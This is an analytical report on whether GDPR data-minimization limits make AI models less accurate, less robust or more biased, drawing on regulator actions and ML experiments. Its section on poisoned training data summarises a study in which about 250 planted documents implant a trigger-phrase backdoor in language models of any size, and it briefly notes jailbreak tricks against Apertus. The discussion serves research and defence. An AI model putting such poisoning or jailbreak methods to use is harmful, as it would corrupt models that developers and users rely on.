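The temporary ban achieved more than the fine. It changed a product within a month, while the fine took nineteen months and a court then struck it down. The power to impose such bans is also less vulnerable to the Rome ruling, because Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any regulator concerned take urgent provisional measures.

In 2024 the Irish regulator went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. That agreement kept personal data out of a model, unlike most of the changes OpenAI made for Italy. But the Cross-Border Data Forum notes that by March 2026 no European regulator except Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, so companies have few precedents to follow.

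Privacy regulators can address some dangers that go well beyond privacy. The Garante demanded age checks from OpenAI, and in 2026 it fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000 for failing to protect data and minors, as Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports. But if a model helps someone write malware or recommends a dangerous drug dose to an anonymous user, the harm may have nothing to do with personal data, and a privacy regulator would have little basis for acting.

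Defenders can fairly answer that partial oversight is better than none, and that Italy acted within days. But this supports strong regulators more than smaller datasets. The exposure and accountability arguments can also conflict, because the GDPR may not cover an anonymous model. A developer that removes enough personal data may therefore remove the regulator's power over the model. A chatbot that stores its users' conversations would still fall under the GDPR, but a model that a company runs on its own machines to design proteins might not.

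## The case that the effect depends on which data are removed

People who take the third position in this dispute think that whether a data limit makes a model better or worse depends on which data it removes. The hospital in the sepsis example can safely delete every patient's surname, but not the records of its few patients with sickle cell disease. On this view, a limit does harm when it removes data that the model needs to do its job, and data minimization rules don't require anyone to remove such data.

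The view that the effect depends on which data are removed could fit almost any result unless it is tied to specific predictions. If it is right, two removals of the same size should have very different effects, and the damage should appear in particular groups or tasks well before it appears in average performance. The view would be wrong if error rose steadily with the number of records removed, no matter which ones.

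### Reliability as part of the purpose

The legal side of the argument depends on Article 5(1)(c), which limits data to what is necessary for a purpose, so a more demanding purpose can make more data necessary. If the hospital's stated purpose is to predict sepsis, records of its most common kinds of patient might be enough. If the purpose is to predict sepsis about equally well in every group of patients it admits, the hospital also needs enough records from the small groups. If the alarm has to keep working when the hospital changes its heart monitors, the hospital needs readings from more than one brand.

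Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, apply this reading to search, recommendation and decision-making systems. On their reading, the word "adequate" may require a company to collect more data, because a model trained on too few people from some group may be inaccurate for that group. The same article of the GDPR requires fairness and accuracy and doesn't rank its principles, so a company can't use minimization to excuse an unfair model.

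Biega and Finck cautiously suggest that adequacy can oblige a company to collect more data, but they cite no court ruling to support this. The weaker claim, that minimization allows the company to collect such data, follows from the text, though special category data still need a separate exception.

People who hold this view also expect data minimization rules to have side effects. Studies of recommendation systems suggest that removing data can affect some users and groups more than others, even when average accuracy barely changes. Deleting one person's ratings can change other people's recommendations, because everyone's data train the same model. The rules may even reward poor engineering. A company whose algorithm needs ten million records can show that it needs them, while a competitor with a more efficient algorithm is limited to one million.

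Removing data can also improve a model. Engineers routinely drop details that don't help a prediction and records that look like errors, and Biega and Finck point out that these practices already minimize data. But the record of a patient with a rare disease may look like an error, so a hospital that removes too many unusual records will lose data on the patients its alarm has the fewest examples of.

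### Where people and developers want the same thing

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities, reached a similar position through economics. In CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), which is about the Digital Omnibus, Marco Bassini and Cristiana Firullo argue that people and AI developers often want the same thing. Patients want a diagnostic tool that works for them, and its developer needs broad clinical data to build one. Speakers of smaller languages want good translation, and developers need text in those languages. Their interests diverge when companies use personal data for purposes that people neither expect nor benefit from. Bassini and Firullo object that the GDPR does not distinguish these situations, and that minimization by default treats rich, representative data as a risk even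 when everyone benefits.

Amazon, Apple, CnaM, Microsoft and Mozilla, all CERRE members, gave the project support or input. CERRE says they are not responsible for the report's contents and that the authors worked independently. Firullo also co-wrote a 2025 report for Amazon on the GDPR's economic impact, which the CERRE report cites several times. The CERRE report's conclusion would suit most of these companies, so its evidence deserves a close look, though these ties don't make the argument wrong.

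CERRE cites a 2018 study in which commercial facial recognition made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and research on language models trained mostly on English. This evidence supports the claim that narrow data make a model worse for the people left out, but it doesn't show that privacy law made the data narrow. The facial recognition study appeared in the year the GDPR began to apply, so the GDPR can hardly explain those errors.

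A patient can also want a good product without wanting to contribute her data to it. A woman with sickle cell disease benefits from an alarm that knows her disease whether or not her own record trained it, and she bears the harm if the training data leak. She might reasonably want everyone else's record in the dataset and her own left out. Bassini and Firullo could answer that nobody would get the alarm if all patients withheld their records, so not every use of data should depend on individual consent. But then the hospital owes her more protection in return, and the shared interest in a good alarm doesn't determine how much of her record it should keep.

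### Turning "necessary" into an algorithm

An engineer can't act on the word "necessary" without some way of measuring it. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, state the rule as an optimization problem. Picture the dataset as a table with a row for each person and a column for each detail. An algorithm decides for every cell whether to keep it or blank it out, and it solves:

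minimize (cells kept), subject to L(model trained on kept cells) − L(model trained on all cells) ≤ α

Here L is the model's average loss, a measure of its error on the original table, and α is the largest acceptable drop in performance. The algorithm looks for the smallest dataset whose model is at most α worse. Because it decides cell by cell, it can keep one loan applicant's medical history and blank out another's. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on data minimization in machine learning, criticizes many common methods because they collect the same details from everybody, which may be more than the purpose requires.

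Much of the legal argument depends on the value of α. The Court of Justice's phrase "just as effectively" suggests a value close to zero, but the GDPR gives no figure. The problem is also impossible to solve exactly at any realistic size. A table of 100,000 patients with 50 details each has five million cells, so there are 2^5,000,000 ways to choose which cells to blank out. Researchers therefore use approximations. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), for example, counts how many input details a model uses. It also notes that nobody knows in advance which details a model's decisions require, and that a model may use unimportant ones as shortcuts.

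In *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2022), Shanmugam, Diaz, Biega, Finck and colleagues limit the number of records instead. They start from the premise that additional data bring diminishing returns. A company collects some data, trains a model, and uses the results so far to predict how performance will improve as the dataset grows (the learning curve). It stops collecting when the predicted gain from more data becomes too small.

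Suppose a model trained on n records has an error rate of 0.08 + 1.2/√n, where 0.08 is the error that no amount of data will remove. A company starts with 10,000 records and keeps doubling the dataset until another doubling would reduce the error by less than 0.2 percentage points.

| Records | Error | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.20% | 0.35 points |
| 20,000 | 8.85% | 0.25 points |
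| 40,000 | 8.60% | 0.18 points |

The company stops at 40,000 records. Suppose 2% of them, or 800, come from a minority group, and the group's error follows the same curve but depends only on its own records. Its error is then 0.08 + 1.2/√800, or 12.24%. Doubling its records to 1,600 would reduce that to 11%, a gain of 1.24 points, which is six times the threshold. The company stops anyway because the group makes up only 2% of the average, so this improvement would reduce overall error by only about 0.025 points.

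The example exaggerates somewhat, since a real model would also learn about the minority from everyone else's records. Still, a stopping rule based on the average will tend to stop too early for small groups. The group would need about 31,000 records before doubling them gained less than 0.2 points. A company that sampled at random would have to collect about 1.5 million records to reach that number, while one that looked for members of the group would need about 30,000 more. Targeted collection also improves the average more efficiently, since doubling only the group's data reduces overall error about seven times as much per record as doubling the whole dataset.

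The company could apply the stopping rule to each group separately, but it would have to know who belongs to which group. If the groups are ethnic or medical, that information is itself special category data. The company would also need a separate curve for each group, and a curve estimated from only a few hundred records may be poor. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* warns that different types of data improve performance at different rates, and that relying on estimated curves alone ignores the uncertainty in them.

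Research on data pruning, in which developers discard the least useful training examples, also suggests that selection matters. Under the curve above, halving the removable error takes four times as much data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) shows that, in theory, error can fall much faster with dataset size than it does under such curves if the developer can rank examples well. That work concerns efficiency, not privacy, and a ranking that lowers average error could still discard a small group's data.

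### What minimized data still reveal

*Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, developed at IBM, that makes details coarser instead of reducing the number of records. It applies to the data a finished model receives when it makes a prediction, not to its training data. The method trains a decision tree, which sorts people with simple questions such as whether they are over 45, to imitate the model. The cut-off points in those questions show roughly how precise each detail needs to be. If there is no cut-off between 46 and 52, the company can ask for an age band instead of an exact age. The method then gives the coarsened data to the original model and measures accuracy by how many predictions stay the same. If accuracy is higher than required, it merges more bands. If accuracy is too low, it restores details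 to their exact form one at a time.

One test used a neural network to predict from survey data how happy people were in their marriages. The network lost no accuracy when the researchers withheld marital status and recorded general happiness only as "very happy" or not. But this protected hardly anyone, because the 2,446 test records still contained 2,054 distinct combinations of answers, compared with 2,085 before. When the researchers accepted a 2% loss of accuracy, the number of combinations fell to 222. Their disclosure risk score fell from 0.788 to 0.047, on a scale where 1 means that every record is unique.

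Nearly all the privacy gained in that test therefore required a small loss of accuracy, and a company could argue that "just as effectively" doesn't require it to accept that loss. The 2% figure also doesn't show who the loss affected. In that version, the method merged Black respondents with those in the category "other", and Goldsteen and colleagues don't report whose predictions changed.

Ganesh and colleagues found a similar mismatch in training data. On a dataset of 11,162 bank customers, their best algorithm kept only 18.75% of the data with a 2% drop in accuracy, and 6.25% with a 5% drop. They then simulated a data breach in which an attacker obtains the minimized dataset and tries to match its records to known individuals or infer the missing values. On a second dataset, of handwritten digits, most algorithms left the risk of a match close to its maximum even after removing about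 80% of the data. The attacker could also guess many of the missing values, because details about a person tend to correlate.

The risk of a match depended heavily on what was removed. Deleting whole records reduced it, because a deleted record can't be matched to anyone. Deleting the least useful columns did little, because the remaining columns could still single people out. Ganesh and colleagues then changed the algorithm to also favor removing the most identifying details. On the digits, this cut the risk of a match by more than half for the same drop in accuracy. Engineers who want privacy apparently have to include it in the objective, because a smaller dataset doesn't guarantee it. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, accordingly measures detection performance and privacy leakage separately.

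These experiments used small datasets and simple models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much of a language model's training text is unnecessary. The mismatch between size and privacy probably also occurs in text, because it comes from correlations and unusual combinations of details, which are common there too.

Ganesh and colleagues also warn that minimization tends to remove data resembling the majority, which leaves minorities more exposed. They argue this without measuring it, but it complicates the third position, because the records its defenders most want to keep for reliability belong to people who are often the easiest to recognize. A hospital that keeps every sickle cell patient's record and removes some of the others may build a fairer alarm, but a leak would disproportionately harm the sickle cell patients.

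### Purposes broad enough to justify anything

Companies define their own purposes for using data. If a purpose can include working reliably for everyone, in every language and under all conditions, critics can fairly argue that the rule limits nothing, because all data become necessary.

Biega and Finck concede much of this. EU guidance rejects "improving user experience" as too vague a purpose, and in 2014 the Dutch regulator issued a cease-and-desist order against Google because "the provision of the Google service" was not specific enough. But they think a video service that gave its purpose as "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely pass, so meeting the requirement depends largely on legal drafting. In their example of an online shop that asks for customers' full dates of birth to recommend products, the dates are irrelevant unless the shop states that its recommendations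 are based on astrology.

They reply that a stated purpose still has consequences. The astrological shop would have no use for its customers' phone numbers. A company that collects addresses for billing can't use them to recommend products by location unless it finds another legal route, such as consent. A company therefore gives up later uses if it drafts its purpose narrowly, but risks failing the test of specificity if it drafts the purpose broadly.

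Defenders of the third position can add that regulators can check whether data makes a model more reliable, as its developer promised. A developer that says it needs personal posts so that its model will work in Sorbian has to show that those posts improve the model's Sorbian, and it could not use that reason to justify collecting another billion posts in German. In the example of the stopping rule, the minority's high error justifies collecting about 30,000 records from that group, but not another 40,000 from everyone.

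Companies could still game such a check. Suppose a hospital builds its alarm on forty lifestyle details when three laboratory results would work equally well. Removing any one of the forty makes the alarm slightly worse, so each looks necessary. The check can also make necessary data look unnecessary. If a nurse and a sensor both record a patient's temperature, the hospital can delete either reading without harm, so neither looks necessary, but it can't delete both. There was also no single set of necessary data in the bank data. When Ganesh and colleagues ran one algorithm on it five times, removing three quarters of the cells each time, no two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than about 26%.

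A regulator would therefore do better to compare whole datasets than to question items one by one. The Cologne court also declined to question individual items. The regulator could ask the hospital to test its forty details against the best small alternative and report the errors for each group of patients. Even then, Biega and Finck accept that proving a dataset is the smallest possible may not be feasible.

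This approach works much better for a sepsis alarm than for a chatbot. A hospital can list the kinds of patients it admits and the mistakes that matter. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do that for every use, but it could list the languages, groups and tasks on which it tests the model, and justify its use of personal data by the effect on those test results. Without such a list, a regulator has little basis for judging whether the data are necessary.

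## Whether models trained only on permitted data know less or break more easily

Developers can test whether a model needs certain data by training two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* for web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. They measured the compliance gap, which is the difference in performance between the two models.

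### The compliance gap

A website's owner can opt out of crawling by listing unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most large training sets, follows this file as it stands when a page is copied, so the archive still holds 2019 pages from a newspaper that opted out in 2024. Fan and colleagues therefore took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every page, old or new, from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and health.

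The researchers compared models in two ways. In the from-scratch design, they trained one model on the full collection and another on the compliant collection, using the same settings and 100 billion tokens for each. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. This design measures the gap directly, but every comparison requires another full training run. In the continued-training design, they took a compliant model near the end of its training and finished training it several times, once on compliant pages only and the other times with one category of opted-out pages added back. This takes less computation and shows which categories matter, but it only approximates the gap because the restored pages are added so late in training.

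On ten standard tests of general knowledge and common sense, the from-scratch model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the compliant model 42.8%. Fan and colleagues then trained a third model without the pages of 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4% of the tokens. They report that it averaged 42.6%.

The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. On the other nine tests it averaged 41.1% against 41.4%. Neither difference means much. Some of the tests were also too hard for models this small. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, both models got about 20% right, as they would by guessing, so their scores can't show whether one knows less. But both scored about 70% on a set of easy science questions, less than a point apart, so the tests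 would probably have revealed a large loss of general knowledge.

The averages hide some losses on a set of factual questions sorted by type, where the compliant model did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims written to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that science and biomedical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist falsehoods. The second explanation is more of a guess, because removing the news publishers did no harm on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, where newspapers should matter most.

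One reason is that other sites republish the news, so removing a source doesn't necessarily remove what it reported. When Fan and colleagues removed the opted-out sites, the share of documents containing a long passage from the *New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

The loss in medicine appeared in the continued-training design. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, restoring the opted-out medical sites raised the model's score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. After only 100 billion tokens, the same addition lowered the first score by 0.4 points and raised the second by 0.6, so the evidence for a medical gap comes mostly from the longer run. Medicine may have shown a gap partly because Fan and colleagues restored more medical text, about 10 billion tokens compared with about 1 billion from the news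 sites.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that its models were small. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles, each with four options. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant one 27.5%, when guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 89.8% correctly without being shown the articles. The small model trained on everything had learned so little from the newspaper that complying could barely lower its score. Larger models memorize more, so the gap could be wider for them, but Fan and colleagues leave that question open.

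This evidence is only indirect for personal data, because websites made these opt-outs, not the people described on them. The opt-outs raised the share of personal blogs in the dataset, whereas data minimization would probably lower it. The medical sites that Fan and colleagues removed were publications such as WebMD and the journals of the American Medical Association, not patient records, so the medical gap is weak evidence of what a model would lose if developers protected patients' data. Republication also works differently for private people, since dozens of sites may repeat a news story but a woman's account of her own infection may exist on only one forum. Fan and colleagues removed whole pages, so they didn't test what happens when a developer keeps a page and masks the names in it.

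### Why the average loss is small

A formula from 2022 helps explain why losing 8% of a dataset need not matter much on average. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a curve to the results. People call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters (N) grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens (D) grows. DeepMind estimated the exponent β at about 0.28.

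If a developer loses 8% of its tokens, D falls by a factor of 0.92 and the data term grows by a factor of 0.92^(−0.28), or about 2.4%. The other two terms don't change. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, DeepMind's values give a total loss of about 2.34, of which the data term contributes 0.34. The cut adds 0.008 to the total, or about a third of one percent.

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI reanalyzed DeepMind's data, found problems with the original fit, and estimated β at about 0.37. With that exponent, the 8% cut raises the data term by 3.1% instead of 2.4%. But the new fit also makes the data term smaller for a model of this size, so the effect on the total hardly changes.

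| Text removed | Rise in data term (2022 fit) | Rise in total loss (2022 fit) | Rise in total loss (2024 fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 21% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 91% | 13% | 11% |

The calculation applies to a developer that has used all the text it can get and then loses some. Fan and colleagues instead trained the compliant model on different text but the same amount as the other model, 100 billion tokens. The formula would therefore predict no gap from quantity, and any gap they found must come from content or chance.

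The formula also assumes that the missing text resembles the rest. If an 8% cut removed most of the good medical writing, it would harm a model's medical knowledge much more than the table suggests.

### Models built from permitted data

Some developers have built whole models under stricter limits than Fan and colleagues studied. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used only text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, wikis, code and old books. They masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, but not names. An open license settles only the copyright question. The court decisions and chat logs still describe living people, so a European developer would also need a legal ground to train on them.

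Kandpal and colleagues first trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on several datasets. Their own dataset, which contains only permitted data, produced the best scores on tests of school and university knowledge. FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection with no license requirement, produced the best scores on most of the other tests. The permitted data did significantly worse on tests of common sense, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA, which asks about practical tasks.

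Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, both called Comma and both with 7 billion parameters. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was much better at code and again worse on HellaSwag and PIQA. The second was trained on 2 trillion tokens and roughly matched Llama 2. To reach 2 trillion, they had to repeat their data, some sources as many as 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. A developer restricted to openly licensed text therefore seems to run short of it well before reaching the amounts that current models use, and the shortage then starts to hurt performance.

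The weakness on HellaSwag is probably the most relevant result for personal data. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text from personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which their collection, the Common Pile, mostly lacks. This supports Meta's claim that models learn something from everyday posts that they don't learn from official documents. Fan and colleagues' compliant collection had a higher share of blogs than the full one, and their models all scored 42.0% on HellaSwag. The two results fit the view that the effect depends on which data are removed. The evidence is only suggestive, since the Common Pile differs from web collections in many ways besides having few blogs. A better test would remove the blogs from one web collection and change nothing else.

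Switzerland's Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, are a much larger example. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by two Swiss universities trained them on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The team applied opt-outs to old pages, as Fan and colleagues had done, and estimated that this removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. They also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, except in the mathematics and code, where their filter too often mistook other strings for personal data. The filter Google described made a similar mistake when it deleted geometric coordinates.

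Before fine-tuning, Apertus scored as follows against Llama 3.1, whose developer, Meta, did not publish its training data:

| Model | General language (%) | Factual knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |

The large Apertus model matches its rival on language but scores almost 8 points lower on facts. Missing data alone doesn't easily explain this gap, because the small Apertus model learned from the same kind of restricted data and beat its own rival on facts. Perhaps restrictions hurt large models more because large models can store more of what the missing pages contained, which would confirm Fan and colleagues' worry about model size. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also suspect that they set the large model's learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, too low.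 Two of their other choices could also have lowered the score: about 40% of the training text was in languages other than English, and the training method discouraged word-for-word recall. The comparison can't separate these causes because nobody trained an otherwise identical 70-billion-parameter model on unrestricted data.

The results for small languages are more encouraging. Apertus 70B translated between German and Romansh, a Swiss minority language, better than Llama 3.3 70B did, in all six written varieties of Romansh. By Google's argument, limits on data should hurt such languages most. But the developers set out to include Romansh and wrote extra training examples for it, which seems to have mattered more than the opt-outs. The result shows that a developer can make up for a loss if it tries, though the opt-outs may still have hurt Romansh.

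Apertus's safety scores are mixed. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, the fine-tuned 70B model scored 31.9, where lower is better. Llama 3.3 70B scored 38.8, but Qwen2.5 72B scored 10.6 and EuroLLM 22B, an open European model, scored 8.0. Apertus scored 10.3 on direct requests and 36.2 on requests that used well-known tricks for getting around a model's training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to pursue resistance to such tricks, partly because anyone can retrain an open model to remove it. They consider filtering the training data a better protection for an open model, because users would have to supply the missing material themselves to train it back in. The scores therefore mostly reflect choices about fine-tuning and are poor evidence that compliant data make a model safer or more dangerous.

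CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing center where the Apertus models were trained, announced a successor, Apertus 1.5, on July 24, 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), it can take in images, reason at greater length, handle longer documents and follow instructions better. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that it is catching up with its rivals but remains weak on key tasks. Most of these improvements are in skills, not knowledge, so they don't help much in estimating how the missing data affected the models.

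Permitted text also tends to be old, because copyright expires. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 155 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. News makes up 47% of it, mainly from historical archives, the largest of which covers newspapers from 1671 to 1994. Old newspapers also raise fewer privacy concerns, because the GDPR protects only living people. But if developers respond to privacy rules by training on older text, their models could write fluently while giving outdated and harmful advice, for example about medicine.

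*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dutch GPT-NL project's collection of 36 billion Dutch tokens, much of it from councils, courts and archives. The paper acknowledges that the collection contains little recent information about the world compared with web data. For the model itself, the project added about 25 billion tokens under agreements with Dutch news publishers and other partners. GPT-NL also needs less knowledge because it is meant to interpret documents that a user or a database supplies, not to answer from memory. Under the necessity test, a developer with that purpose would find it harder to justify training on millions of people's posts, but would also lose less by leaving them out.

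GPT-NL is also one of the few projects that tried to remove personal data in general and then checked the result by hand. In a sample of 100 documents, van Oort and colleagues found some places where the filter had replaced harmless text and none where it had missed personal data. The sample is too small to rule out occasional misses. If the filter missed personal data in 3% of all documents, a random sample of 100 would still contain no misses about one time in twenty. They published no test scores with the corpus, so the effect of the over-removal on model performance is unknown.

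### Unfamiliar and misleading inputs

A model can learn as much as another and still fail more often when its inputs change, as the sepsis alarm might with a new brand of heart monitor. Whether a larger dataset protects against this depends on what the extra records contain. Another 100,000 records from the old monitor would add almost no information about the new one. Training on 1,000 records from several other brands might help more, because the model could learn not to rely on the quirks of any one brand.

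The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP recognized objects in sketches and unusual photographs far better than earlier models. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested several explanations for this robustness, including the size of the dataset and the use of captions. When they used CLIP's training method on captioned images from ImageNet, a standard research dataset, the resulting model was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet model. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the variety of its training images.

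Adding more sources of data doesn't always make a model more robust, however. Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six web datasets and on mixtures of them. Each dataset helped with some kinds of unfamiliar image but not others, and a model trained on a mixture of two was often less robust than one trained on the better dataset alone. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed drawings and other artistic images from a web dataset and trained CLIP models on the remaining photographs. These models were much worse with drawings than the original model. The original had apparently coped with sketches largely because it had already seen many of them, which makes its success weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar images.

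That finding makes record removal riskier than the average scores suggest. If models handle unusual inputs mostly because they have seen similar ones, removing a whole kind of text or image should cause failures on that kind, while removing 8% of every kind should change very little. Attribute removal may do even less harm. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang and colleagues (2022) blurred the faces of people who happened to appear in the pictures, and the accuracy of models trained on the blurred pictures fell by at most about one percentage point. This is direct evidence about personal data, but only for object recognition, where faces rarely matter.

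Training a model to withstand hostile inputs can take many more examples than ordinary training. In adversarial training, a developer alters training examples to fool the model and then trains the model to get them right. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed why this can require more data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. For example, a model that adds up 10,000 faint clues will give each clue slightly the wrong weight if it is trained on only a few examples. On an ordinary input, the resulting errors mostly cancel out, but an attacker who can change every clue slightly can make them all add up. In the simplest case they analyzed, the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy stayed constant as clues were added, while the number needed to withstand an attacker grew roughly with the square root of the number of clues. With 10,000 clues, that is on the order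 of 100 times as many examples.

This is a good argument that data limits could make models easier to fool, but the extra examples may not have to be personal. Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, got much of the benefit from 500,000 extra unlabeled images, and later researchers had success with generated images. A developer of an object recognizer could choose pictures without people in them, but a hospital has less choice because every example of a patient is personal data.

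For language models, the closest evidence is Fan and colleagues' finding that the compliant model was worse at resisting false claims. This is a single result from small models, and they didn't establish which missing pages caused it. If the cause was missing newspaper pages, the remedy would be to license some newspapers, and the lack of private people's data would explain little of the weakness.

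### Poisoned training data

Developers copy billions of web pages to train models, and anyone can publish one, so an attacker can plant text that teaches a model hidden bad behavior. Researchers call this poisoning. Large datasets seemed to offer some protection because the planted pages would be a smaller share of the data. If they do, data minimization would make models more vulnerable by reducing the amount of clean data.

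Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using clean text in proportion to model size. To this they added a fixed number of documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough at any size.

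The attack was mild, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for much larger models or for more harmful behavior, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a similar attack somewhat, so clean data can provide some defense. But within the range they tested, the size of the clean dataset made little difference.

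This result weakens an argument on each side. Removing clean text shouldn't make a model much easier to poison, since the number of planted documents stays the same. But removing text at random doesn't protect the model. If an attacker has planted 500 documents, a random 8% cut leaves about 460 of them, and discarding half the dataset leaves about 250. The model becomes much safer only if the developer removes the planted documents themselves or the sources they came from.

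Smaller collections from better-known sources could help protect against data poisoning. A developer can check a court archive or a publisher's back catalog far more thoroughly than a billion unknown pages, and an attacker would have trouble inserting 250 rulings into the records of a Dutch court. When collecting web pages for their corpus, van Oort and colleagues checked the license of each large site by hand and kept only 37 million words. They were looking for copyright problems, but people who inspect sites by hand are also more likely to notice a strange one.

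Permission to use a document is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted, though. Anyone can put an open license on a page, and the Common Pile includes wikis and discussion forums that accept contributions from the public. Opt-outs can even make a dataset less trustworthy, because they remove edited sources such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, which block crawlers, but not pages planted by attackers, who would never opt out. Repeating a small collection to get enough training text, as Kandpal and colleagues did, adds another risk because the model then trains on any planted document several times.

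A filter for personal data wouldn't catch most poisoned documents either, because they don't need to mention anyone. Data minimization is more likely to help when it keeps users' conversations out of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that the success of an attack on fine-tuning also depended more on the number of planted examples than on their share of the data, and a public chatbot collects text from anyone who uses it. A company that trains on those conversations has to trust its users or screen what they write. A company that deletes them prevents poisoning through conversations, but also loses records it could have used to learn how people attack its model.

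## How data limits affect bias and its measurement

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, removing 8% of a web dataset barely changed a small model's average scores. But an average can hide a gap between groups of people, as it did for the sepsis alarm. Google argues that limits on personal data will widen such gaps. Whether they do depends on what causes the gap. A hospital that holds no data on ethnicity also may not know that it has a gap between ethnic groups.

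### Which gaps more records can close

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's average error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the details it has. If two patients have identical records and only one develops sepsis, no model can tell them apart. Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is the error that comes from choosing a type of model that can't fit a group's pattern, such as a straight line for a risk that falls in childhood and rises in old age. This meaning is narrower than unfair treatment. Variance is the error that comes from which records happened to be in the training data. A model that learned about sickle cell disease from twenty patients might behave quite differently if it had learned from another twenty.

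The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in bias, variance and noise. More records reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only more details about each person reduce noise. Removing records therefore tends to increase variance, which a hospital can fix later by collecting more records, but that won't fix the noise that removing attributes can add. For example, if the hospital deletes every sickle cell diagnosis, another 100,000 records without diagnoses won't replace the missing information about which patients have the disease.

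Chen and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners the model classified as low earners) shrank by 40%. The gap in false positives was about 8 percentage points, and they estimated that it would still be about 8 points with unlimited data. Missing details may explain some of the errors. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men, possibly because the recorded details explained men's salaries better.

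A model can be more accurate for a small group than for a large one. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from clinical notes, the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the total, while White patients made up 71%.

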